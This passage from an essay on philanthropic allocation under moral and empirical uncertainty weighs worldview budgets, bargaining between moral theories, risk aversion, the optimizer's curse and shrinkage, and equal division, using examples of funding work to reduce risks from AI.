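Karnofsky begins with the case against diversifying. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to get hens out of cages spared over 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much should still think they do 100 times as much good, and someone who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters should give them nothing. The two charities are roughly equal only if the number of hen years worth one human year falls in a narrow range. So it seems a funder should make a best guess about that number and give all the money to the charity it favors.

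Against this, Karnofsky gives several reasons to diversify, which apply when a funder finds more than one worldview highly plausible and funding each has strongly diminishing returns. Some of these reasons also support spreading money under a single ranking.

The most direct argument for separate budgets is that spreading money across worldviews raises expected value when returns diminish, but a ranking by marginal value would already spread the money in that case, so this is no reason to reserve budgets. Karnofsky guessed that, in causes such as risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good when spent on the best of them and 1 unit when spent on any of the others. At that rate, ten such sums would do 10 units of good if they all went to the best worldview, and 5 + 9 = 14 if spread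 evenly. The argument for spreading also requires a common measure of good, and it fails if one worldview's projects are better by orders of magnitude.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons doesn't need a common measure. If people with permanently different values made an agreement before they knew how much money each would have, they might decide that anyone who ended up far richer than the others would put some money into everybody's most important causes. With the same rate of diminishing returns, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still achieve half as much there as if they had spent it all on that cause, while the others would gain a great deal. A funder torn between value systems could follow the agreement that people with those values would have made. A single ranking doesn't follow such an agreement, because it applies one set of values to every project.

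Diversifying also gives a funder *option value*, the ability to change course later. A foundation that has spent years hiring specialists and supporting a field can expand its work there quickly if the worldview behind that field comes to look stronger. A ranking can in principle include this benefit in a project's score, but an estimate of how many basis points of risk the next grant removes will usually leave it out.

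Karnofsky's remaining reasons are more practical. A foundation with varied causes can apply lessons from one to another, advise donors with different outlooks, show the public what it values, and keep its staff interested. If it backs ten long shots in very different fields, it can hope for at least one success, which would help it judge its methods. These benefits come from variety, though, so category budgets could provide them too. The last benefit is also weaker for a funder of work on AI catastrophes, who can rarely tell whether a grant prevented anything.

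Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The case for diversification also doesn't determine how large each share of the budget should be.

### Putting worldviews on one scale

The main alternative to separate budgets is to treat doubt about values like doubt about facts, by *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. Philosophers use *choiceworthiness* to mean how strong the reasons for an action are according to a moral theory. A person averages each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighting each theory by their credence in it, and picks the option with the highest average.

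A funder with 50% credence in each view would score security at (15 + 29) / 2 = 22. Tyranny's average weight is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, so all four projects return to their original scores, and the funder gives $30m each to security and audits. Judged on the liberty view, this merged budget removes 183 points of harm-weighted risk, up from 132 under separate budgets. Judged on the survival view, it removes 69, down from 78.

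The calculation assumes that a catastrophe other than tyranny is equally bad on both views. The funder could instead assume that the worst possible catastrophe is equally bad on both. That would halve the liberty view's figures, giving security a score of 14.75 and the other three projects 12 each. It would then be unclear where half of the $60m should go. The funder has to choose one of these scales, or some other, and neither view includes a way to compare it with the other.

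A good argument for using a common scale anyway is that people often can't tell whether their doubt is about facts or values. A funder unsure how much weight to give tyranny may be wondering whether people would eventually overthrow it or how bad it is to live without freedom. It would be strange if the funder had to find out which before deciding what to do.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty are so alike. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but there is no common unit for comparing a theory that only forbids and permits acts with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. They also think that someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise instead of treating the choice as a gamble and maximising expected choiceworthiness.

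Their example is Jane, who has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory on which soup kitchens are five times as good as deworming. If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming:

- choiceworthiness on the theory that favours deworming: 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d*;
- choiceworthiness on the theory that favours soup kitchens: *d* + 5 × (100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d*;
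- expected choiceworthiness: 0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

Each extra per cent that Jane gives to deworming raises the total, so she should give it all her money. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this result unattractive and think she should split her money 60 to 40. Diminishing returns could make some split optimal, but that split would match her credences only by coincidence.

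The 60–40 split might be appealing only because people habitually spread money across a list of options. Lloyd considers this worry in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, and others offered the reverse put four fifths into stocks. Lloyd answers that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better than any intuition in favour of such savings plans. That is fairly weak evidence, because the arbitrary income bands strongly affected even people who knew they were arbitrary. But a 60–40 split follows Jane's credences, not the number of charities on her list, so it avoids the savers' mistake.

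### Bargaining between worldviews

Kaczmarek and colleagues build their preference for splitting into a theory they call the Moral Marketplace. It works as follows:

1. Imagine a representative for each moral theory, and give each one a share of the money equal to the person's credence in that theory.
2. Work out how the representatives would spend their shares if they made no deals. This is the *disagreement point*.
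3. Let them make a deal if all of them prefer it to the disagreement point.
4. If several deals qualify, choose the one with the largest *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two representatives, it is one representative's gain over the disagreement point multiplied by the other's.

Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals. If both representatives gain 4, the product is 16, but if one gains 2 and the other gains 6, it is 12.

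Jane's representatives have nothing to offer each other, so she splits her money 60 to 40. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that each representative values its own project at 10 points, the other's at −10 and malaria nets at 3. Without a deal, both end up with 0 points, but if they agree to put all the money into nets, both end up with 3.

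The survival and liberty representatives can make a deal too. Without one, they spend $30m on alignment research and $30m on audits. If each moves $15m to security, the survival total rises from 78 to 84 and the liberty total from 132 to 153. The deal with the largest Nash product is slightly different, as the table shows.

| Method | Where the $60m goes | Total on survival view | Total on liberty view |
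|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, no trade | $30m each to alignment research and audits | 78 | 132 |
| Bargaining | $30m to security, $17.25m to alignment research, $12.75m to audits | 86.25 | 148.5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | $30m each to security and audits | 69 | 183 |

Security gets nothing from separate budgets because it isn't the favourite on either view. It is a close second on the liberty view and only three points behind the leader on the survival view, so it is a natural compromise. Bargaining improves on separate budgets by both standards, but whether it improves on expected choiceworthiness depends on the standard.

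No one has to compare survival points with liberty points to reach this deal. If the funder multiplied every liberty figure by ten, every Nash product would be ten times as large, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

Separate budgets also limit the influence of unlikely theories with enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost sure that a religion is false but accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. If the donor has 1% credence in the religion, and it implies that donating to missionaries does a million times as much good as donating for malaria nets, then expected choiceworthiness favors the missionaries by roughly 10,000 to 1. In the Moral Marketplace, the religion's representative controls only 1% of the money.

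Bargaining doesn't always provide such protection. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) leaves open the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the theories fail to agree. Some disagreement points let a theory with 1% credence determine the decision, because failing to agree would be terrible by the majority theory's standard and only slightly bad by the minority theory's. Giving each representative their own share of the money makes this less likely. But a representative with 1% of the money could still demand large concessions for giving up a project that would do great damage by everyone else's standards.

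Some choices don't involve money that a person can divide. For these choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. In one example, a flood has trapped ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and the rescuer gives equal credence to two theories of how much animals count. One theory values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the other values it a quarter as much. Protecting one shaft saves all the animals in it but none in the other, while leaving both alone saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. Tossing a coin between the representatives' favourite shafts is worth an average of 15 on the equal-value theory and 7.5 on the other. Leaving both shafts alone is worth 6 + 12 = 18 on the equal-value theory and 6 + 3 = 9 on the other, so the representatives agree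 to do that without tossing the coin.

Sometimes no deal is possible, as when a man could stop a runaway trolley from killing two people by pushing a third in front of it, and has 10% credence in a theory on which he should push. A lottery would give him a 10% chance of pushing. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable, and offer a variant in which he takes the option most likely to win the lottery.

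### Bargaining over one decision or several

The outcome of bargaining can depend on how many decisions the representatives discuss at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1m either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. The choice of charity matters far more under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters far more under common-sense morality. The table gives the utilitarian value of each combination, followed by the common-sense value.

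| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the representatives discuss both decisions together, each concedes the one they care less about. Jenny lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on both theories. If they discuss the decisions separately, they have nothing to trade. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method, Jenny should then toss a coin for each decision, which is worth an average of 0 on both theories.

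Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any choice of how much to include in the bargain is arbitrary unless it covers everything Jenny will ever do, which is impractical. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover every plan she can decide on now. She can't settle the rest of her life today, but she can easily settle these two questions together.

This rule is reasonable for one person but harder to apply to an organisation. A board that approves a whole year's grants at once can make trades that would be impossible if one team settled the AI grants and another the biosecurity grants. The rule suggests that a foundation should bargain over the largest set of grants it can decide on together. But then how it organises its meetings affects where its money goes, even when its values and grant applications stay the same.

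### Guarding against the worst case

Some arguments for diversifying don't mention moral theories at all. They recommend it as protection against backing the wrong project entirely.

Suppose a funder with $60m is considering two projects, one against takeover by misaligned AI and one against AI-assisted tyranny. Each $10m could remove 0 to 30 points of harm-weighted risk if spent on the takeover project, or 0 to 20 if spent on the tyranny project. The funder won't say which values are more likely. If all the money goes to the takeover project, the worst case is that it removes no risk when the tyranny project would have removed 6 × 20 = 120 points. If it all goes to the tyranny project, the worst case is that it removes no risk when the takeover project would have removed 6 × 30 = 180.

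A split of $36m for the takeover project and $24m for the tyranny project limits the loss to 72 either way, because 2.4 × 30 = 3.6 × 20 = 72. No other split has a smaller worst-case loss. Minimising the largest regret this way gives each project a share proportional to its highest possible value.

The result depends entirely on those two maximum values, which the funder must guess. If the funder thought the takeover project could remove as much as 180 points per $10m, the project's share would rise from 60% to 90%, however unlikely that outcome was. Someone who distrusts invented probabilities has at least as much reason to distrust these maximums.

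*Risk aversion* gives a less extreme reason to diversify. A risk-averse funder prefers a certain amount of good to a gamble with the same average. Suppose the funder has 60% credence that only Project A does any good and 40% credence that only Project B does. A funder who simply wants the most good on average gives A everything. But suppose the value the funder places on an amount of good rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling counts equally. If *x* is A's share, the funder then maximises

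0.6 × log *x* + 0.4 × log(1 − *x*)

which is highest when *x* = 0.6, so the money follows the credences exactly. With a weaker aversion to risk, such as valuing the square root of the good done, A would get about 69%.

This result is closely connected to bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight each theory by credence in their Nash product, and show that maximising it is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's expected gain. They don't count this equivalence in the method's favour. Because the logarithm applies to expected gains, the method can rank a 60–40 split of the money equally with a 60–40 lottery that gives all of it to one charity. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

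Risk aversion about helping others can also lead a donor to reject the option that everyone they might help would prefer. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of saving both of two people, or save exactly one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor will choose to save one person for certain. But both people would prefer the gamble, because it gives each of them a 60% chance of survival instead of 50%.

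Risk aversion is even harder to justify for a funder who is trying to prevent a single catastrophe. A project that is certain to remove half a percentage point of risk and one that has a 50% chance of removing a full point both lower the chance of the catastrophe by half a point, so people are equally safe with either. Karnofsky likewise thinks a foundation should aim to be neutral about risk, because failing to do any good doesn't have special consequences like those of going bankrupt.

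### Do fixed budgets waste opportunities?

Critics of worldview diversification object that fixed budgets make a funder inconsistent about how much different kinds of good are worth. Suppose a foundation sets aside one fixed sum each year for animal welfare and another for AI risk, and measures progress in animal points and AI points.

In the first year, the foundation spends animal money on a grant worth 10 animal points, although the same sum would have bought 2 AI points. It also spends AI money on a grant worth 3 AI points, although that sum would have bought 5 animal points. If it is making the best use of its money, 10 animal points must be worth at least 2 AI points, and 3 AI points must be worth at least 5 animal points. An animal point is therefore worth between 0.2 and 0.6 AI points.

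In the second year there are fewer good animal projects and more good AI projects. The foundation spends animal money on a grant worth 3 animal points, although the same sum would have bought 6 AI points. This choice makes sense only if an animal point is worth at least 2 AI points, which contradicts the first year's range.

The inconsistency leaves the foundation worse off by both standards. If it had moved one grant's money from AI to animals in the first year, it would have gained 5 animal points and lost 3 AI points. Moving the same sum from animals to AI in the second year would have gained 6 AI points and lost 3 animal points. Together, the two moves would have gained 2 animal points and 3 AI points.

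Part of the problem comes from fixing budgets by the year. A foundation with only one worldview would also waste money if it had to spend the same sum every year, whatever projects were available. Each worldview's manager could avoid much of this waste by saving money for better years. But some projects can't wait, and then it may be better for one manager to borrow from another.

Defenders of separate budgets think such loans are dangerous. Suppose the manager of the AI budget becomes more alarmed every year and borrows more and more of the animal money, promising to repay it when the danger passes. The loans may be sensible if the alarm is justified, but if it is mistaken, the danger may never seem to pass and the animal budget may never be repaid. Separate budgets are meant to protect against this kind of mistake. A single ranking offers no such protection, because one exaggerated set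 of estimates can move one type of project to the top and keep it there.

The managers could agree in advance on what would count as evidence that the alarm was wrong. For example, the AI manager might have to repay a loan if AI systems couldn't do some specified task by 2029. Reaching such an agreement takes work. Even if the terms are fair, a borrower facing a new emergency may refuse to repay, so someone with authority over both budgets has to enforce them. A lender can also lose when a loan succeeds, because the borrower's achievements may raise the foundation's credence in the borrower's worldview and so reduce the lender's future share.

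A perfectly efficient market between budgets might not be desirable, because funding could swing too much from year to year. If animal welfare received $100m one year, $20m the next and $300m the year after, few organisations could keep their staff. Fixed budgets give up gains from trade partly in exchange for stability. This is worthwhile only while those gains are modest, and a foundation won't know whether they are unless it makes some attempt to compare projects across budgets.

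### Are worldview budgets carving-invariant?

Worldview budgets might depend on how a funder divides up the worldviews, just as category budgets depend on how the funder divides up the risks. One test is to split a worldview into two that differ only in name. Suppose a funder has 60% credence in the survival view and 40% in the liberty view, and a colleague then lists the survival view as two views with 30% credence each.

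| How the funder divides the money | Survival share before the split | Survival share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to credence | 60% | 60% |
| Equally | 50% | 67% |
| Everything to the most credible worldview | 100% | 0% |

Shares in proportion to credence pass the test, because the credences of a worldview's two halves add up to the credence of the whole. Equal shares fail it in the same way as equal category budgets. Giving everything to the most credible worldview fails completely. When the survival view is split in half, the liberty view, at 40%, is more credible than either half and gets all the money, although the funder still thinks the survival view is more likely to be right.

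Some philosophers defend that last rule, which they call *My Favourite Theory*. Its main appeal is that it needs no common scale. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed a way to stop arbitrary splits from affecting it, which Gustafsson restates in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). They count two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories would give different instructions. The two halves of the survival view would then count as one theory and get the money back.

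The philosopher William MacAskill offered a counterexample. Suppose someone is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, but is unsure how much more. Each possible answer counts as a separate theory because it might change some future choice. Lloyd gives a case of this kind in which 98 theories have 1% credence each and one has 2%. If one act is best under all 98 theories and the opposite act is best under the other, someone using My Favourite Theory would follow the theory with 2% credence.

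Gustafsson replies that the objection must assume one of two things. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead them through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the 98 theories belong together, in which case there is a natural way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This answers the charge of arbitrariness only if someone can state that natural grouping. The difficulty is worse for worldviews, because they include factual beliefs. Almost any two people's worldviews would lead to at least some different grants, so Gustafsson and Torpman's test would divide a funder's beliefs into countless worldviews, each with a tiny credence.

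Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose a funder has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%, but doesn't know which one. After the news, the funder can choose either the project that is best on the leading theory, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, or a compromise worth 4 on both. A funder who follows My Favourite Theory always chooses the leading theory's best project. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the news will support it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on both theories, compared with 4 for always choosing the compromise.

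Bargaining passes the splitting test only if the representatives' influence depends on credence. Suppose two representatives, with equal credence behind them, are dividing a fixed gain. If one receives a share *x*, the Nash product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 1/2. Now suppose two identical representatives take that one's place. Since they want the same thing, both benefit from the whole of *x*, and the product becomes *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*). This is largest when *x* = 2/3, so listing the same theory twice raises its share from a half to two thirds.

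The same thing happens in the deal over security. If the survival view has two representatives with $15m each instead of one with $30m, the best deal raises funding for alignment research from $17.25m to $20m and cuts funding for audits from $12.75m to $10m.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prevent this by raising each representative's gain to the power of the credence behind it. Before the split, the product is *x*^(1/2) × (1 − *x*)^(1/2). Afterwards it is *x*^(1/4) × *x*^(1/4) × (1 − *x*)^(1/2), which is the same, so the share stays at a half. They call this property "clone independence". Kaczmarek and colleagues divide the starting money by credence but use the equal-weight product for gains from trade. They describe the difference as unimportant for their purposes, but it matters to a funder who wants the allocation to stay the same however the worldviews are divided.

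Worldview budgets pass the test for identical halves, but they aren't fully carving-invariant, because merging worldviews that differ can change where the money goes. Suppose the funder with equal credences decides that the survival and liberty views are two versions of one worldview, "preventing AI catastrophes", and gives tyranny its average weight of 1. The $60m then goes to security and audits, and alignment research loses its $30m. The funder's credences and the facts haven't changed, but the funder now averages a disagreement that the separate budgets used to protect. There is no standard number of worldviews, and one fund uses 14.

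The credences may also depend on how the worldviews are listed. People who judge a danger more probable when they see its parts listed separately could easily give a worldview more credence when its variants are listed separately. Budgets set in proportion to credence would then have the same error.

A further difficulty is that a funder can treat the same factual belief as a scenario or as a worldview. Suppose the funder has 10% credence that AI systems will soon be able to seize power. Project A would remove 300 basis points of risk per $10m if this belief is true and none if it is false. Project B would remove 20 either way. If the funder treats the belief as a scenario, A's expected reduction is 0.1 × 300 = 30 basis points per $10m, so A ranks ahead of B. If the funder treats it as a worldview, A gets 10% of the money, or $6m out of $60m.

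Treating the early danger as a scenario seems right here, since harm is measured the same way in both outcomes and the funder can average them. The case for a separate budget is stronger when worldviews disagree about what counts as harm, as the survival and liberty views do. Karnofsky's definition of a worldview covers both kinds of disagreement, so a funder who adopts it still has to decide which beliefs to average and which to give their own budgets.

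## What happens to the ranking when the estimates are wrong?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the funder knows what each project would achieve. Real funders have only estimates, some too high and some too low. These errors don't cancel out when the funder ranks the projects, because an overestimated project is more likely to reach the top.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten projects would each remove 10 basis points of risk per $10m. The funder doesn't know this and estimates each one separately, with a *standard error* of 5, so the estimates are typically off by about 5 and are as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 17.7 on average, so a funder who spends $10m on that project expects to remove about 17.7 basis points but removes 10.

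Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, someone choosing among three equally good options overestimates the chosen one by about 85% of the standard error, and someone choosing among 30 does so by about twice the standard error.

The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options with evenly spaced true values. Their program contained a mistake, which they corrected in 2007 after a reader noticed it.

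| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate as first published, in standard errors | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the options are one standard error apart, people choose the best one almost three quarters of the time but still overestimate the value of their choice by half a standard error.

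If all ten estimates are equally reliable, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even if its value is overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem is excessive optimism about the result, not bad decisions. The funder shouldn't expect 17.7 basis points from the project, or turn down a safe 15 basis points elsewhere to fund it.

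The order itself goes wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose five of the ten projects have long track records, so their estimates have a standard error of 2, and the other five are speculative, with a standard error of 10. All ten are still worth 10. The highest estimate averages 12.3 among the established projects and 21.6 among the speculative ones, so a speculative project ranks first about nine times in ten.

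A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* showed how choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to a worse result. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is marked with an estimate of how many. One is marked 50, with almost no error. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but the reader distorted their estimates by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest came out at 60. Someone who trusts the estimates takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

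Category budgets offer little protection against overestimation. Marks (2013) describes a "satisficer's curse": when people choose an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds some positive threshold, they overvalue it. The manager of a misuse budget who funds everything above a certain score will therefore be disappointed too. In the example of ten projects with a standard error of 5, a funder who picks the top two overestimates them by an average of 6.4 basis points. If the funder splits the projects into two categories of five and picks the best in each, the average overestimate is 5.8 basis points.

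### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the funder would have expected of such a project beforehand. This is *shrinkage*, which moves an estimate towards the average of a comparison group, and moves it further the less reliable it is. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula is:

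corrected value = group average + weight × (estimate − group average)

weight = spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the projects' true values within the group, and the error is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the group average is 10 and the spread is 3.

| | Speculative project | Established project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 25 | 14 |
| Standard error | 10 | 2 |
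| Weight | 9 / (9 + 100) = 0.08 | 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69 |
| Corrected value | 11.2 | 12.8 |

The established project now ranks first. The speculative one would need an estimate of about 44 to tie with it. If every project in the group had the same standard error, they would all have the same weight and the order wouldn't change.

The result depends heavily on the spread. If it were 20 instead of 3, the corrected values would be 22 and 14, and the speculative project would rank well ahead. Funders can't observe the spread directly, because estimates also differ through error. They can try to estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates, which should work if errors are independent of true values. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 6 and a standard error of 5, the spread is √(36 − 25) = 3.3. But if the standard error is really 5.8, the spread is only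 1.5.

The corrected values are also estimates, based on guesses about the group, and some critics object to them for that reason. But a funder who makes no correction is guessing too. Leaving an estimate unchanged means giving it a weight of 1, which is right only if the estimate has no error or if true values have an unlimited spread.

GiveWell makes a rougher correction to its deworming estimate, which relies mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment. It multiplies the benefits found in the research by 0.13. It doesn't make a separate correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because the necessary quantities are hard to estimate. A funder who applied both corrections could discount the estimate twice for the same weakness.

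The formula also assumes that each project's error is independent. If a funder overestimates the chance of an AI takeover, every alignment project's score will be too high, and so will the average of any group of these projects. Shrinking towards that average won't remove the error. The funder has to correct the takeover probability and then recalculate all the scores.

### Choosing the comparison group

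Shrinkage needs a comparison group, and risk categories are an obvious source of groups. But this makes the ranking depend on labels again.

Suppose security for model weights has an estimate of 22 with a standard error of 3, and the spread within each category is also 3. The estimate and the category average then each get a weight of one half. Security's corrected value is 16 if the funder files it with misuse projects, which average 10, and 20 if the funder files it with power-concentration projects, which average 18. Audits have an estimate of 20 with the same standard error and belong with the power-concentration projects, so their corrected value is 19. A funder with only $30m would therefore pay for audits in the first case and security in the second, even though the evidence about both projects is the same.

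A project's category can be evidence of its value. If misuse projects have usually disappointed, a funder should be more sceptical of the next one. This reasoning is harder to apply to security, because it belongs to more than one category.

One solution is to put all projects in a single group. If half of them are misuse projects and half are power-concentration projects, the overall average is 14 and the spread is 5, because the categories differ as well as the projects within them. Security then has a weight of 25 / (25 + 9) = 0.74 and a corrected value of 19.9. Relabelling can't change that value, but the funder loses any information about likely success that the categories provided. The average also depends on who applies, so many weak applications would lower it.

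Another solution is to let a project belong to several groups. If misalignment projects average 14, misuse projects 10 and power concentration projects 18, the mean of the three averages is 14 and security's corrected value is 18. But if the funder splits misuse into biological and cyber misuse, each averaging 10, the mean of the four averages is 13 and security falls to 17.5. The funder can prevent this by weighting each category's average by that category's share of the project's estimated effect. Security removes 7 basis points of misalignment risk, 8 of misuse and 7 of power concentration, so the weighted average is (7 × 14 + 8 × 10 + 7 × 18) / 22 = 13.8, and the corrected value is 17.9. Splitting misuse can then change the result only if the two parts have different averages.

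A funder could also compare projects by features instead of categories, such as whether a project needs a new law, whether the team has done similar work, and how many steps lie between the grant and any reduction in risk. A statistical model would predict a project's value from these features, and the funder would shrink the estimate towards the prediction. Calling security a misuse project would then not change the estimate. But someone has to choose the features, and the model needs past projects with known results, which are scarce in work on AI catastrophes. With few examples, statisticians usually also shrink each feature's influence. Under common methods, a feature listed twice under different names then gains influence.

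Better evidence about the security project makes the choice of group less important. If the project's standard error fell from 3 to 1, the weight on its own estimate would rise to 0.9. Its corrected value would then be 20.8 if grouped with the misuse projects or 21.6 if grouped with the power-concentration projects, and it would rank above audits in both cases.

### Is it safer to divide the money equally?

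If estimates are this unreliable, a funder might do better to ignore them and give every project or category the same amount. The best-known evidence for this comes from investing. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with the *1/N rule*, which splits the money equally among N assets. They estimated each method's inputs from past returns and then tested it on later returns.

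Across seven datasets, no method consistently beat 1/N on any of three measures: the *Sharpe ratio* (the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of returns), the certain return an investor would accept instead of the risky portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example of how small errors can do so much damage. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money into each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the standard method puts 635% of the money into the first and −535% into the second. A negative holding means the investor borrows the asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less.

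With data like those from the American stock market, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of returns to beat 1/N for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. DeMiguel and colleagues used 1/N only as a benchmark and did not recommend it. They expected optimisation to win when the record was long, the assets were few, and the best portfolio was much better than an equally weighted one.

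Later researchers disagreed about how general the result was. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attributed it to estimating expected returns from short samples. They constructed more than 50,000 portfolios and found that optimisation usually did better with longer samples or simple but plausible assumptions. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) cites work by Kirby and Ostdiek, whose two strategies relied on only a few estimated quantities and beat 1/N even after trading costs. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

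But 1/N has remained hard to beat. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat 1/N on individual datasets than in the original, but none beat it on every dataset and measure.

### Why grants are different from shares

A funder can't repeat the 635% mistake, because grants can't be negative. The worst it can do is give everything to poor projects. If returns are constant, dividing the money equally does no better on average than choosing projects at random. In the running example, giving $15m to each of the four projects removes 109.5 basis points of risk, and giving $30m to each of two randomly chosen projects removes the same amount on average. Any ranking that tends to choose better projects than chance will remove more on average.

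Investors also spread their money to make returns less volatile. A funder trying to prevent a single catastrophe has little reason to do this, as the discussion of moral hedging explained. Grants probably also differ more in value than shares do. Investors buy shares that look cheap until the price rises, which keeps expected returns from differing too widely. No similar market evens out the value of grants, so a funder who divides money equally may give large sums to projects that achieve almost nothing.

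Diminishing returns strengthen the case for equal division. Suppose again that each $10m given to a project achieves three quarters of what the previous $10m did. The table compares equal division with a correct ranking and a reversed one, in which the funder swaps the scores of the best and worst projects and those of the middle two.

| How the funder divides $60m | Basis points removed |
|---|---|
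| Correct ranking | 104.5 |
| $15m to each project | 100.4 |
| Reversed ranking | 96.3 |

Dividing the money equally reduces risk by about four basis points less than following the correct ranking, and about four more than following the reversed one. A funder whose ranking is somewhat better than chance should therefore follow the ranking, though the benefit is small when the projects are this similar.

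The funder has even less data than the investor. DeMiguel and colleagues thought 120 months of returns were far too few, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much a grant reduces the probability of one.

Equal division also depends on how the projects are listed. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves that equal division (1/N) is the best choice for an investor whose beliefs about the assets are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the assets' names would not change those beliefs. A funder who knew nothing about four projects would be in this position. But if someone then listed one of them as two half-sized projects, the funder would have to decide whether to treat all five entries alike.

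Some portfolio rules avoid this. In *Properties of the most diversified portfolio*, Choueifaty, Froidure and Reynier (2013) propose "invariance properties" that an unbiased method should have. One is that listing an asset twice shouldn't change the total amount invested in it. The 1/N rule and equal category budgets both fail this test.

The *most diversified portfolio* passes this test. It maximises the ratio of the assets' average volatility, weighted by their shares, to the volatility of the whole portfolio. Two copies of an asset always move together, so dividing money between them changes neither number. If the two original assets are equally volatile, the copies' combined share therefore stays at one half. An investor can detect copies from price records, but a funder would have to ask whether two projects would fail for the same reasons. Although this is harder to measure, it can reveal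 a duplicate that has a new name.

A funder can give the estimates partial weight. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that moving a portfolio towards equal shares is especially valuable over short periods, when estimates are noisiest. Shrinkage has a similar effect on grants. If the estimates in a group contain almost no information, their weights are close to zero and every corrected value is close to the group average. If the projects also have the same diminishing returns, ranking by marginal value divides the money almost equally among them. As the estimates improve, more of the money goes to the better projects.

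### How well can anyone estimate effects on AI risk?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, is less helpful on this question than its size suggests. It is a *Delphi study*, in which people give anonymous estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was, within five years, to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100bn in financial losses.

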